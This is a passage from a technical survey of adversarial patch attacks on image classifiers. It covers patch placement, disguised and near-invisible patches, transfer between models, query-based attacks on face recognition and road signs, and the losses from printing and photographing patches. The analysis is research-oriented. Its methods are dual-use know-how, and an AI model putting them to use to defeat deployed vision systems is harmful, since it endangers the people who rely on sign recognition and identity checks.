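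| Random start, then four directions tried per step | 100.0% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the search could improve the result by almost nothing. On the road signs, moving the patch step by step added only 3.4 points to the result for random positions. The large jump, from 12.5% to 95.4%, came from moving the patch out of the corner.

The "random" row is a kind of search, because each image was tested with patches at up to 33 different positions. If patches had a 10% chance of success at each of 33 positions, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed on 97% of images. Real positions are not independent, but the calculation shows how a low success rate at each position can produce a high rate overall. Some of the jump may also come from patches that covered part of the sign, since the protected centre makes up only a tenth of the picture.

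### A map of weak positions

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) kept the patch's pattern fixed and changed only its position. The study pasted ready-made universal patches at every second pixel of 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs, up to 12,544 positions per image, and recorded ResNet-50's prediction each time. The full plan, with ten patches, three sizes and 50,000 images, would need about 19 billion classifications. The first release covers two patches and 2,000 images, or roughly 150 million classifications.

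The team also proposed a way to choose a position that takes little computation and doesn't require access to the classifier under attack. A separate segmentation model estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object rather than the background. The attacker slides a patch-sized square over the image, adds up the estimates inside it at each position, and puts the patch where the total is highest.

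The table shows how often the patches changed ResNet-50's answer on images it had classified correctly. The last column counts an image if a patch changed the answer at any position on the grid.

| Patch | Width | Random position | Segmentation rule | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Electric guitar | 50 pixels | 32% | 36% | 94% |
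| Electric guitar | 25 pixels | 19% | 22% | 82% |

The last column comes from a separate test, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is far too large to dismiss. Position matters more for the smaller patches, which succeed about four times as often in the best position as in a random one.

The segmentation rule captures only a small part of that gain. With the large plate patch, it beat random placement by 6.5 points on average across the four ordinarily trained networks (the paper's text gives 8), and beat the best of four preset positions by 13. Kimhi and colleagues found that most of the weakest positions lay on the object, but much of the object was not especially weak. Their segmentation model was also trained on a dataset with only 20 kinds of object, so it can't help when the photograph shows something else.

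The best-position figures probably overstate what the adversarial pattern contributes. Even when the team shrank the patches to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, some position changed the classifier's answer on about 70% of images. Little of the original pattern can survive such shrinking. With thousands of attempts per image, a few will cover a detail the classifier relies on, and many ImageNet photographs have a second plausible label it can switch to. The paper reports no control with a plain grey square of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from covering part of the image.

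### What a corner test misses

A test with the patch in one corner covers only one mask in M, the set of masks the attacker may use. If the attacker can choose any of them, the success rate at the best position is at least as high as in the corner, and on the road signs it was about eight times as high. The rate in the corner can also be low because the defender prepared only for that position. When Rao and colleagues trained a road-sign network only on patches near the top left corner, its error was 3.0% with the patch there and 93.9% when the patch could move.

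Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched more thoroughly on ImageNet. They tried a 16 by 16 patch at 365 positions in each image, with 20 optimisation steps at each position and another 480 at the most promising fifth, or about 42,000 steps per image in total. Accuracy fell to 1.2% for ResNet-50 and to 0% for the transformer DeiT-small. The attack by Fu and colleagues on a single square of the same size had reduced accuracy to 24.0% and 6.3% respectively, though on different images.

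Not all of that difference comes from position. Lovisotto and colleagues reported that DeiT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-small, kept 13.1% accuracy against a patch fixed in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0% in the same corner with a better optimiser, so the earlier attack fell short because of its optimisation rather than the patch's position. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that position matters little on such transformers.

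The attacker's access determines whether to measure a patch at its best position or average over positions. Someone who edits an image file can try every position before sending it. Someone who leaves a sticker on a table can't control where it will appear in the photograph, so the average describes that threat better. An attacker who can touch the object has some control over the position, and some black-box attacks only move a ready-made sticker around on it. A corner test doesn't represent any of these attackers particularly well, but it is useful as a scientific control.

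### Disguising a visible patch

Brown and colleagues tried two ways of making their toaster patch look less suspicious. One keeps the patch close to a chosen starting picture:

maximise the usual objective over p, subject to ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

Here p_orig is the starting picture, and every value in the patch must differ from it by less than ε. The other method penalises the patch's L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and applies a peace-sign mask during the optimisation. Because the penalty is not a hard limit, a few pixels can stray far from the tie-dye colours if that helps the attack enough.

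Both methods leave the patch easy to see. The aim is for a passer-by to see a peace-sign sticker and think nothing of it, much as the black and white stickers Eykholt's team put on road signs can pass for graffiti. Brown and his co-authors report that a disguised patch keeps much of its effect on the classifier, but they did not test the disguises on people.

According to the summary by Karmon and colleagues, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as an undisguised one covering 10%. A round patch would have to grow from about 36% of the image's width to 67%. Against the linear classifier from earlier, a disguise that halves how far each value can move would double the area needed. For a sticker on a table, this may defeat the purpose of the disguise, since even a harmless-looking object is hard to miss when it fills a third of the picture.

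### Blending into the picture

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tried to make the patch itself invisible. Their attack (the name stands for "invisible adversarial patch") is white-box, targeted and specific to one image. It uses a square of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of a 224 by 224 image, and begins by choosing where to put it. For every possible position, it adds up this score over the pixels in the square:

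score = J / Sens, where Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

J is the pixel's value on a Grad-CAM map for the correct label. Sens estimates how readily a person would notice a change to that pixel. σ is the horizontal or vertical variation among neighbouring pixels, whichever is smaller. Sens is low where σ is high, because people notice changes less in busy textures. A straight horizontal edge varies only vertically, so its σ is low and it counts as a place where changes would show. The small constant λ prevents division by zero.

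Dividing by Sens is the same as multiplying by σ + λ. The table shows the effect with invented averages for three regions of a dog photograph.

| Region | J | σ + λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth muzzle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Shaggy fur | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Grass in the background | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The patch goes on the fur, which matters to the classifier and can hide changes.

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels it will replace, instead of a black square or random noise. Each step then changes it by

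δ ← δ − η · ḡ ⊙ (δ / Sens)

where δ is the patch and ḡ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a pixel's red, green and blue values. Because the three values share one gradient and the formula multiplies it by the current value, all three change by the same percentage. A brown pixel of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 might become 0.69, 0.46 and 0.23, which is the same brown but 15% brighter. An ordinary attack could raise the red and lower the green, turning the pixel pinkish.

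Keeping the colour means the attack can adjust only 7,056 brightness levels instead of all 21,168 values in the patch, and it can never change a fully black pixel. There is no limit on how far the brightness may move. The loss also includes a penalty for visible changes, but it seems to have very little effect, since removing it in Dutta and Zhang's own tests left both the success rate and the visibility almost the same. Replacing the colour-preserving step with Adam, a standard optimiser, raised success from 99.4% to 100% but made the patch obvious.

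The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with "toaster" as the target. The table compares IAP with four other attacks at the same patch size. GDPA blends a pattern made by a generative network into the picture. MPGD limits each change inside the patch to 16/255. SSIM measures how closely the patched area resembles the original, with 1 meaning identical.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: SSIM | Swin Base: success | Swin Base: SSIM |
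|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's patch | 99.1% | 0.01 | 97.9% | 0.003 |
| LaVAN | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.004 |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 0.35 | 85.1% | 0.36 |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 0.79 | 70.5% | 0.80 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 0.94 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

IAP patches match the original image much more closely with almost no loss in success rate, and the closer match also helps them get past defences that look for conspicuous regions. However, the patch has to be large enough. On Swin Base, a patch covering 2% of the image was both less effective and easier to see, with a success rate of 72.2% and an SSIM of 0.64.

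Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of images, one clean and one patched, to 28 people with a background in machine learning and asked which image was adversarial. The participants picked out the IAP image 4.2% of the time and the MPGD image 94.5% of the time. Seeing the two versions side by side makes a patch easier to spot, but participants could also answer that both images looked clean, and the obvious MPGD patches in the same session may have made that answer more tempting for IAP. If participants had been forced to choose one image, guessing would have given 50%, and any higher score would have revealed differences they could see but weren't sure about.

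### Would so faint a patch survive printing?

An invisible IAP patch would almost certainly fail as a sticker. It is a slightly altered copy of one part of one photograph, so the print would have to line up exactly with the scene behind it and would stop matching as soon as the camera moved. The patch is also optimised for only one position, without random shifts, rotations or changes in lighting. Small colour errors in printing could be as large as some of the changes the attack depends on.

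Dutta and Zhang report no print test of this version, so they have not shown that an invisible sticker works in print. Their optimisation can produce a working printed sticker, but the 70% success rate they report is for a variant that starts from a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels. They optimised that variant at four different positions. They tested the untargeted attack on 25 images, five of each of five kinds of object, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

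A less extreme disguise has worked in print. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a thin patch around the edge of traffic signs, coloured to resemble the sign. They optimised it over random transformations and avoided very dark and very bright colours, which printers reproduce poorly. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The patches fooled the network they were computed on in 78.3% of cases and three other networks in 43% to 52%. All four networks correctly classified the same signs printed without patches.

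This is encouraging for the attacker, but the conditions were favourable. Ji and colleagues printed patches that had already worked digitally, and they printed each sign and its patch as one picture, so nobody had to align a sticker. The patch was also visible. On the colour-difference scale they used, differences of 10 or more are clearly noticeable, and they set their threshold at 12.

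## Attacking a model whose internals are unknown

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's gradients, which an attacker can't compute without the weights. The attacker can instead compute the patch on a surrogate model and use it on the target, which is called transfer. The other option is to send the target altered images and learn from the scores or labels it returns.

### Transfer from one surrogate

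A patch computed on a single model rarely produces the target label on another. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used VGG19 to compute a patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, each covering 9% of the image. The patches produced the target label on 98.2% of images on VGG19 but on only 0% to 1.7% on four other networks. The patches still caused other errors, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%.

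Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, got similar results with universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. Patches made on a ResNet reached their target 94.9% of the time on that network and 3.3% of the time on a VGG network. Patches made on the VGG network reached their target 99.6% of the time on that network and 0.0% of the time on the ResNet. Segmentation models seem to behave the same way. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that a patch is useful in practice only against the model it was trained on.

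### Why several surrogates help

A linear example shows the benefit of using an ensemble of surrogates. Suppose that each model's weight for a given pixel is the sum of two parts. The first is +0.1 in every model, because all the models learned from similar photographs. The second is +0.2 or −0.2, at random for each model. The attacker can brighten or darken each pixel by one unit.

Suppose each pixel's weight is the sum of a part shared by all models, +0.1, and a part private to each model, equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2. With one surrogate, the total weight is +0.3 or −0.1, so the attacker brightens half of the pixels and darkens the other half. This gains an average of 0.2 per pixel on the surrogate, but on an unseen model the gains and losses cancel on average. With three surrogates, the average weight is negative only when all three private parts are −0.2, which happens one time in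 eight. The attacker now brightens seven pixels in eight and gains an average of 0.075 per pixel on an unseen model, but the average gain on the surrogates falls to 0.125.

Adding surrogates therefore works much like adding random rotations, since both average away whatever helps in only one case. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies this to CLIP, using universal perturbations that are not shown to be patches. It picks suitable surrogates from a larger pool at each step, and transfer improves as the number of surrogates grows.

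### ImageNet-Patch

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of patch transfer. The team computed ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each with a different target label, on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. They optimised the patches on 20 photographs, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They then pasted each patch into 5,000 other photographs, producing 50,000 images that anyone can use to test a new classifier.

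They ran 127 classifiers on these images and gave detailed figures for 15, including the three surrogates. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Used to make the patches? | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Inception v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
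| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist faint noise | No | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Best of the models trained on extra data | No | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

On the 12 unseen models, targeted success ranged from 0.3% to 10.6%. An unpatched image would get any particular label about 0.1% of the time, so the patches clearly have some effect on GoogLeNet and Inception v3. GoogLeNet also ranked the target among its top five labels on 32.6% of images, so the patches came close on many images where they failed.

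The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because an opaque square can cause errors just by hiding part of the object. This may explain most of the damage to the noise-resistant ResNet-50, which lost 15.5 points but almost never gave the target label. Pintor and colleagues tested random patches as a control but reported the results only as plots.

Brown and colleagues' held-out-model test gave a more favourable picture of transfer, but its target closely resembled one of the surrogates.

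### Newer targets

In 2025, Kimhi and colleagues reused the "plate" patch from this set. Placed at random positions without rotation, it changed the prediction on 57% of the images that ResNet-18, one of the surrogates, had classified correctly. For three networks outside the ensemble, the figures were 48% (MobileNet-V2), 39% (ResNet-50) and 37% (EfficientNet-B1). So untargeted success drops much less than targeted success when the patch is used on a new model, though these figures also include errors caused by the patch covering the object.

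*Vision Transformers* found that patches designed for convolutional networks also worked on transformers that decide whether an image shows a person. The transformers' resistance depended strongly on the scale and method of their pre-training. That fits the last row of the table and the small effect that Kumar and Agarwal's borrowed patches had on ViT-B/16. Models that resist transferred patches aren't necessarily robust, since patches computed with ViT-B/16's own weights fooled it on most images. A transfer test gives a lower bound on what an attacker can do, and Pintor's team recommend theirs only as a quick first check.

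There is less evidence on patches against vision-language models. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested universal patches on models that interpret infrared images. Against OpenAI's CLIP, the average success rate over five infrared datasets was 95% to 97%, regardless of which of three datasets was used to compute the patch. Results for other models depended more on the dataset. However, these tests measured transfer to new images, and the experiments above suggest that transfer to a new model is much harder.

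### Random search over content and position

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. Croce and colleagues' method changes the patch at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It requires the target's class scores, not just the winning label. In one untargeted attack, the patch is 20 by 20 pixels and covers 0.8% of the image.

1. Start with a black patch and paint 1,000 squares of random size and position onto it. Each colour channel is either fully on or fully off, so there are eight possible colours.
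2. Put the patch in the image, query the classifier and record the correct label's lead over its strongest rival.
3. On four steps out of five, paint one more random square onto the patch. The squares are about 13 pixels wide at first and shrink to single pixels. Towards the end, each change affects only one colour channel of one pixel.
4. On every fifth step, move the patch instead. The first moves can be up to 168 pixels in each direction, and this limit shrinks steadily to zero.
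5. Query the classifier again. If the correct label's lead has fallen, say from 2.1 to 1.8, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
6. Stop when the lead is negative, which means the classifier is wrong, or after 10,000 queries.

Random search makes smaller changes to the patch as it proceeds, just as gradient methods shrink their step size. The large early changes find a rough solution, and the small later ones refine it. Random search can also easily optimize the patch's position, which moves in whole pixels and has no useful gradient.

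Croce and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet images. The targeted attacks used a random target for each image, a 40 by 40 patch and up to 50,000 queries. For comparison, the table includes the attack by Rao's team that moves the patch while computing it, once with the real gradients and once with gradients estimated from queries. The median query counts, in brackets, include the images on which the attack failed.

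| Attack | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 87.8% (429) | 79.5% (438) | 72.7% (14,407) | 55.6% (34,775) |
| Estimated gradients | 55.1% (7,230) | 40.6% (10,000) | 23.9% (50,000) | 18.4% (50,000) |
| Real gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Hiding the ResNet's weights barely protects it from untargeted attacks, since random search comes within three points of the white-box attack. Hiding them gives much more protection against targeted attacks, which need tens of times as many queries.

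The method can also make universal patches. It scores each change on 30 images at once, with the patch at a random position in each, and switches to new images and positions every 10,000 steps. Patches of 50 by 50 pixels reached their targets on unseen images 70.8% of the time on the VGG network, where the best transferred patches managed 3.3%. The price is 100,000 steps of 30 classifications, or three million per patch. (The paper's main text gives the budget as 100,000 queries, but its appendix makes clear that each step uses 30.)

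### Placing ready-made textures

Yang's team had already tried to save queries by searching over far fewer values. A 40 by 40 patch has 4,800 values, but their method searches over only five per patch: two coordinates for its position in the image, the choice among 30 textures for the target label, and two coordinates for the piece to cut from that texture.

PatchAttack prepares its textures in advance with VGG19. For each label, it takes training photographs, masks out the background and records which of the network's features tend to occur together, regardless of where they appear in the image. It groups these records into 30 clusters per label and generates an image to match each cluster. The result is a dictionary of 30,000 texture images, which show, for example, leopard fur without a leopard.

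Reinforcement learning then trains a small network, called the agent, to choose where to put the textures. The agent proposes a placement, the target model classifies the image, and the agent's reward rises with the probability of the target label. The agent becomes more likely to choose placements with higher rewards. If one patch isn't enough, a second agent adds another.

On ResNet-50, with up to ten patches each covering 4% of the image, the attack produced the target label on 99.7% of images. It covered 10% of the image and used 8,643 queries on average. An untargeted version with up to eight patches of 2% cut accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% with 983 queries. Plain coloured rectangles also worked for untargeted attacks, since they can hide evidence for the correct label, but they produced a chosen label only 25.9% of the time because they add little evidence for it.

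The texture dictionary seems to matter more than the reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues replaced the agent with a simpler sampling method that used the same textures, the targeted success rate stayed at 99.8%, though the average number of queries rose to 14,345.

The attack designed by Yang's team also relies on the freedom to add patches. When Croce's team limited it to one patch, the same size as their own, its targeted success rate was 5.1% on VGG and 6.0% on ResNet. A defence that assumes a single small patch would therefore face a much weaker version of the attack.

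### An ordinary sticker

In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary cartoon stickers with their patterns unchanged, and searched only for where on a face to put one and how far to rotate it. They did not let the sticker cover the eyes or mouth, partly to avoid interfering with checks that the camera is looking at a live person.

They first tried one sticker at every permitted position on 2,000 photographs. On over 96% of the faces that the sticker could disguise, the successful positions formed clusters, so a good position usually has other good ones next to it. Their search starts with 120 random placements, combines the better ones and tries the eight positions around the best. Once the model's score for a wrong identity is close to its score for the right one, the search switches to raising the score for that wrong identity. They use a 3D model of the face to bend the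 sticker in software so that it follows the cheek or forehead.

The untargeted attack with the most effective sticker fooled three face-recognition models on 64% to 76% of photographs from one dataset. Successful attacks took about 480 to 630 queries. Trying every position at 30 angles took more than 11,000 queries and raised the rates by only three or four percentage points. No tested placement of that sticker worked on the remaining fifth to a third of faces. Untargeted attacks on a commercial face-recognition service succeeded less often, between 39% and 46% of the time.

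The team also put real stickers on people's faces and filmed them turning their heads. The models gave a wrong identity in 82% to 98% of frames for the nine people reported. These rates are higher than the digital ones, perhaps because the results cover only "some subjects" and because neighbouring frames are much alike. When the search ignored the curve of the face, the range was 33% to 60%.

### Do patches need fine control of pixels?

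The sticker's success shows that an attacker can cause errors without choosing any pixel values, but not that pixel values are unimportant. In the test on three models, Wei and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which succeeded up to 51% of the time. For simplicity, they always used the model's second guess for a face as the target. That is about the easiest target available, and someone who wants to open a particular person's account can't choose it. Face recognition also has to separate thousands of people who look broadly alike, so a small disturbance may be enough to make a model mistake one for another.

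The sticker attack also needs a separate search for every face. It varies the sticker's placement instead of its pattern. The toaster sticker relies on its pattern, which took hundreds of steps to compute but works almost anywhere on the table. Fine pixel control therefore seems necessary for a patch that must produce any label the attacker chooses in many scenes, but not for one that only has to cause some error on one object.

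Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, used plain black or white rectangles on road signs. They found positions at which the same rectangle made a classifier misread a stop, a yield and a merge sign. This is weak evidence because they searched and tested on the same three images. Their most effective single black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign, so it may have worked mainly by hiding the sign.

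### What each route costs a physical attacker

An attacker can compute and print a transferred patch without any access to the target model, but can't tell beforehand whether it will work. It usually fails when the goal is to make an unfamiliar model output a chosen label.

An attacker can get that feedback by querying the target, which is quick if it accepts uploaded files. Wei's team used software to paste stickers into the images for all their queries and put on a real one only after the search had finished. With a camera at a gate, every query would require placing a real sticker. At 30 seconds per attempt, 478 placements would take four hours. Random search would be worse, because four out of five steps change the pattern and so require a new printout. Its median of 429 queries would require about 340 new printouts. Even at 30 seconds per query, a targeted attack with 14,407 queries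 would take five days without a break.

Even a patient attacker would have trouble with the later steps. Random search keeps a change if it improves the score slightly, but two photographs of the same scene differ a little in framing and light, and those differences could easily affect the score more than recolouring one pixel. The attacker may also see only whether a gate opened, while all three query attacks need scores.

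Combining the routes looks more practical. Wei and colleagues, in their survey of physical attacks, describe an attack on face recognition that cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens by searching for the pattern and position together. At 30 seconds each, 50 queries would take 25 minutes.

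## Printing and photographing a patch

A patch changes several times between the attacker's screen and the classifier. The printer replaces some of its colours, the light in the scene makes it brighter or darker, and the camera blurs small details and adds noise. Software then compresses the photograph and shrinks it to the classifier's input size.

### Faint noise on paper

An early measurement of these losses used faint noise over whole images instead of patches. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed noise for Inception v3, added it to ImageNet photographs and used an office printer to print the results beside unaltered copies. They photographed the pages with a phone, and software used QR codes in the page corners to straighten each photograph and crop out the pictures. They held the phone roughly straight in front of the page in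 ordinary indoor light, and deliberately left the angle, distance and lighting otherwise uncontrolled.

The team made the noise in three ways. The "fast" method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the full limit ε. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of 1/255 and recomputes the gradient each time. The "least-likely class" method takes the same steps, but towards the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability for the original image.

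To measure how much of an attack was lost, they defined the destruction rate:

destruction rate = images that regain their correct label / images that the noise had made the classifier get wrong

Both counts leave out images that the classifier got wrong without any noise. If the noise causes 50 errors and the classifier labels 20 of those images correctly in the photograph, the destruction rate is 40%. The table gives the rates for randomly chosen images.

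| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each condition used 102 images, and the noise caused errors on only some of them, so the 12.5% was probably calculated from about 50 images. Even so, the overall pattern is clear. Stronger noise usually survived better, and noise from the fast method survived better than noise from the others at every strength.

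Least-likely-class noise was the strongest attack in the image file but the weakest once printed and photographed. At the highest limit, it cut accuracy to 1.0% in the file but only to 60.0% in the photographs, not far below the 71.1% for photographs of unaltered images. Fast noise cut accuracy to 36.3% in the file and 36.4% in the photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried using only images on which the attack had already succeeded with at least 80% confidence. This lowered the destruction rate for the strongest fast noise to 5.1%, but raised the rate for the strongest basic iterative noise from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that printing destroys. The patch with the highest confidence on screen may therefore not be the best one to print.

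The destruction rate can make an attack look more durable than it is, because photographing a printed page causes errors even without an attack. In the set of images chosen for the strongest fast noise, the classifier identified every unaltered image correctly from the file but only 81.8% of them from the photographs. The weakest least-likely-class noise apparently had no effect after printing, since accuracy was 93.1% on photographs with the noise and 92.2% on those without it.

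### Why blur does more harm than dim light

Kurakin and colleagues then made simple changes in software to 1,000 images with the strongest adversarial noise. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20% of those made with the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples made with the iterative methods.

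The linear classifier from earlier suggests why. If two neighbouring pixels have weights of +0.4 and −0.4, the attacker makes the first white (1) and the second black (0), which adds 0.4 to the target's score. Halving the light changes the values to 0.5 and 0, which weakens the pattern but still adds 0.2. But if blur averages the two pixels, both become 0.5 and their effects cancel, so a finely tuned pattern loses the differences between neighbours that it depends on.

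A patch suits printing because the attacker can make it both strong and coarse. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, a study of printed eyeglass frames, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) needed to change pixels by only 1.7 on average when they could alter a whole face in the image file. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, about 13 times as much. Changes as small as those to the face would be lost in the printing error, but a patch can change a pixel value by 100 or more.

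A printed patch needs a strong pattern that is also broad enough to survive blur and small movements. The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues changed pixels by very large amounts but still failed when shifted by one pixel.

### Colours outside the printer's range

A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show. The range it can produce, called its gamut, depends on the inks and the paper. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printer substitutes one it can make, usually a duller one.

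Shrestha and colleagues measured a gamut for their study of decals on vehicle roofs. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a standard scale of perceived colour difference on which a person can just see a difference of about 1. For one colour in twenty, the difference was 24.9 or more. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid on average.

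These figures apply to one printer and one kind of paper. A better printer could reproduce more colours, but every printer has a limited range, or gamut, and a patch that relies on pure, saturated colours will change more when printed than one that doesn't.

### Detail too small for the image

The same study gives a formula for how much fine detail reaches the image. It counts how many of the patch's own pixels, called texels, fit across a single pixel of the photograph:

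ρ = R g / s

R is the number of texels across the decal, s is the decal's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. With 256 texels, 0.056 m per pixel and a 2 m decal, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2 texels per pixel. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, so each image pixel averages a block of roughly 50 texels. A checkerboard of single black and white texels would come out grey, and a stripe has to be 5.6 cm wide to fill one pixel. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the decal by a matching amount throughout the optimisation, so that its effect doesn't depend on detail that will be lost in the image.

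The formula also applies to a sticker on a table, as long as g describes the image that the classifier receives. If a 224-pixel-wide input shows one metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm. A 10 cm sticker stored as 256 texels across then has about 11 texels per pixel. A sharper camera would not help, because the software shrinks the photograph before classifying it.

Doubling the distance doubles ρ. A slanted view has a similar effect in one direction, since a flat decal looks only half as wide from 60 degrees off the perpendicular. In simulated images, Shrestha and colleagues found that a decal's success against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 fell steeply with both distance and slant. From nearly overhead, the decal hid the vehicle in 69.1% of views at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres and in 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Over all altitudes, it succeeded in 28.9% of views within 10 degrees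 of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Success varied much less with the time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%.

Loss of detail probably isn't the whole explanation. The decal had been optimised only for views within 8 degrees of vertical, so its failure at steep angles is unsurprising. Each altitude range also contained only 55 to 68 views. But the small effect of lighting agrees with the software tests by Kurakin and colleagues, in which changes in brightness did little harm.

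### Noise and processing in the camera

Repeated photographs of the same scene differ from one another. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next, and the largest difference in any pixel averaged 75 out of 255.

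They also compared patches in image files with photographs of the printed versions. Even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, 99% of the pixels differed. They take this as evidence of printing error, but it is weak evidence because the figure counts even a difference of one brightness step, and most pixels change by that much even without printing. The 216-colour chart is a much better measure of how a printer changes colours.

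A camera also processes an image before saving it. In most cameras, each point on the sensor records only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the other two values from neighbouring points. The software usually also sets the exposure and colour balance, smooths out noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. These steps can mix neighbouring pixels and damage a fine pattern, even in a sharp photograph. None of these studies measured the effect of a camera's processing separately. Kurakin's test of JPEG compression comes closest, but it covered only one step.

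### Penalties for unprintable and uneven patterns

An attacker can prepare for these losses while computing the patch. For the eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues added two penalties to the attack's objective, one for colours the printer can't produce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

They call the colour penalty the non-printability score, or NPS. For one pixel with colour q, it is the product of the distances from q to every colour p in a printable set P:

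NPS(q) = product over p in P of |q − p|

The score is zero if the pixel matches a printable colour exactly. For example, if a printer can make only black (0, 0, 0) and a dull red (0.8, 0, 0), a pixel of either colour scores zero.

| Pixel colour | Distance to black | Distance to dull red | NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull red (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bright red (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
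| Bright green (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The penalty therefore pushes a bright red pixel towards dull red, unless the brighter colour helps the attack enough to outweigh the penalty.

To find the printable set, the team printed a palette that sampled a fifth of all colours and photographed it. This gave more than 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 to save computation. If colours are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, thirty distances of 0.6 multiply to about 0.0000002, so many unprintable colours would have a penalty close to zero. Unless the code rescales the distances, the term may have had little effect. The product also depends on the palette, so scores based on different palettes aren't comparable. Shrestha and colleagues rely mainly on a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest ink, which avoids the problem,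 and keep NPS mostly for comparison with other studies.

The smoothness penalty is called total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

Here r(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole pattern. A 4 by 4 square of one colour has a total variation of 0. If its left half is black and its right half white, the total is 4, because the colour changes once in each of four rows. A checkerboard with eight black and eight white pixels has a total variation of about 18.7. Sharif and his co-authors prefer smooth patterns because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, and because smooth patterns look more like ordinary objects.

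The full objective is:

minimise over r: Σ loss(x + r, target) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

The loss falls as the target becomes more probable, and the first sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker's face. The two weights worked, but the team couldn't try many others. They report no test with either penalty removed, so the success of the printed frames doesn't show how much each penalty helped.

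The team also measured the printer's colour errors and, just before printing, adjusted every colour to compensate. For example, if the printer turns a requested 0.7 into 0.6, an attacker who wants 0.6 requests 0.7. This can correct predictable errors within the printer's gamut, but it can't produce a colour the printer can't make.

For *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later printed an image containing all 16.8 million colours that a standard image file can store. They photographed the print and found the smallest region without dents that contained every colour in the photograph. They then moved each colour in their example eyeglass designs to the nearest one in that region, and trained a neural network on the results to generate new frames. This method uses far more of the printer's range than 30 colours do, but the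 region may include some unprintable colours because a printer's real range can have dents.

### Printing errors as random transformations

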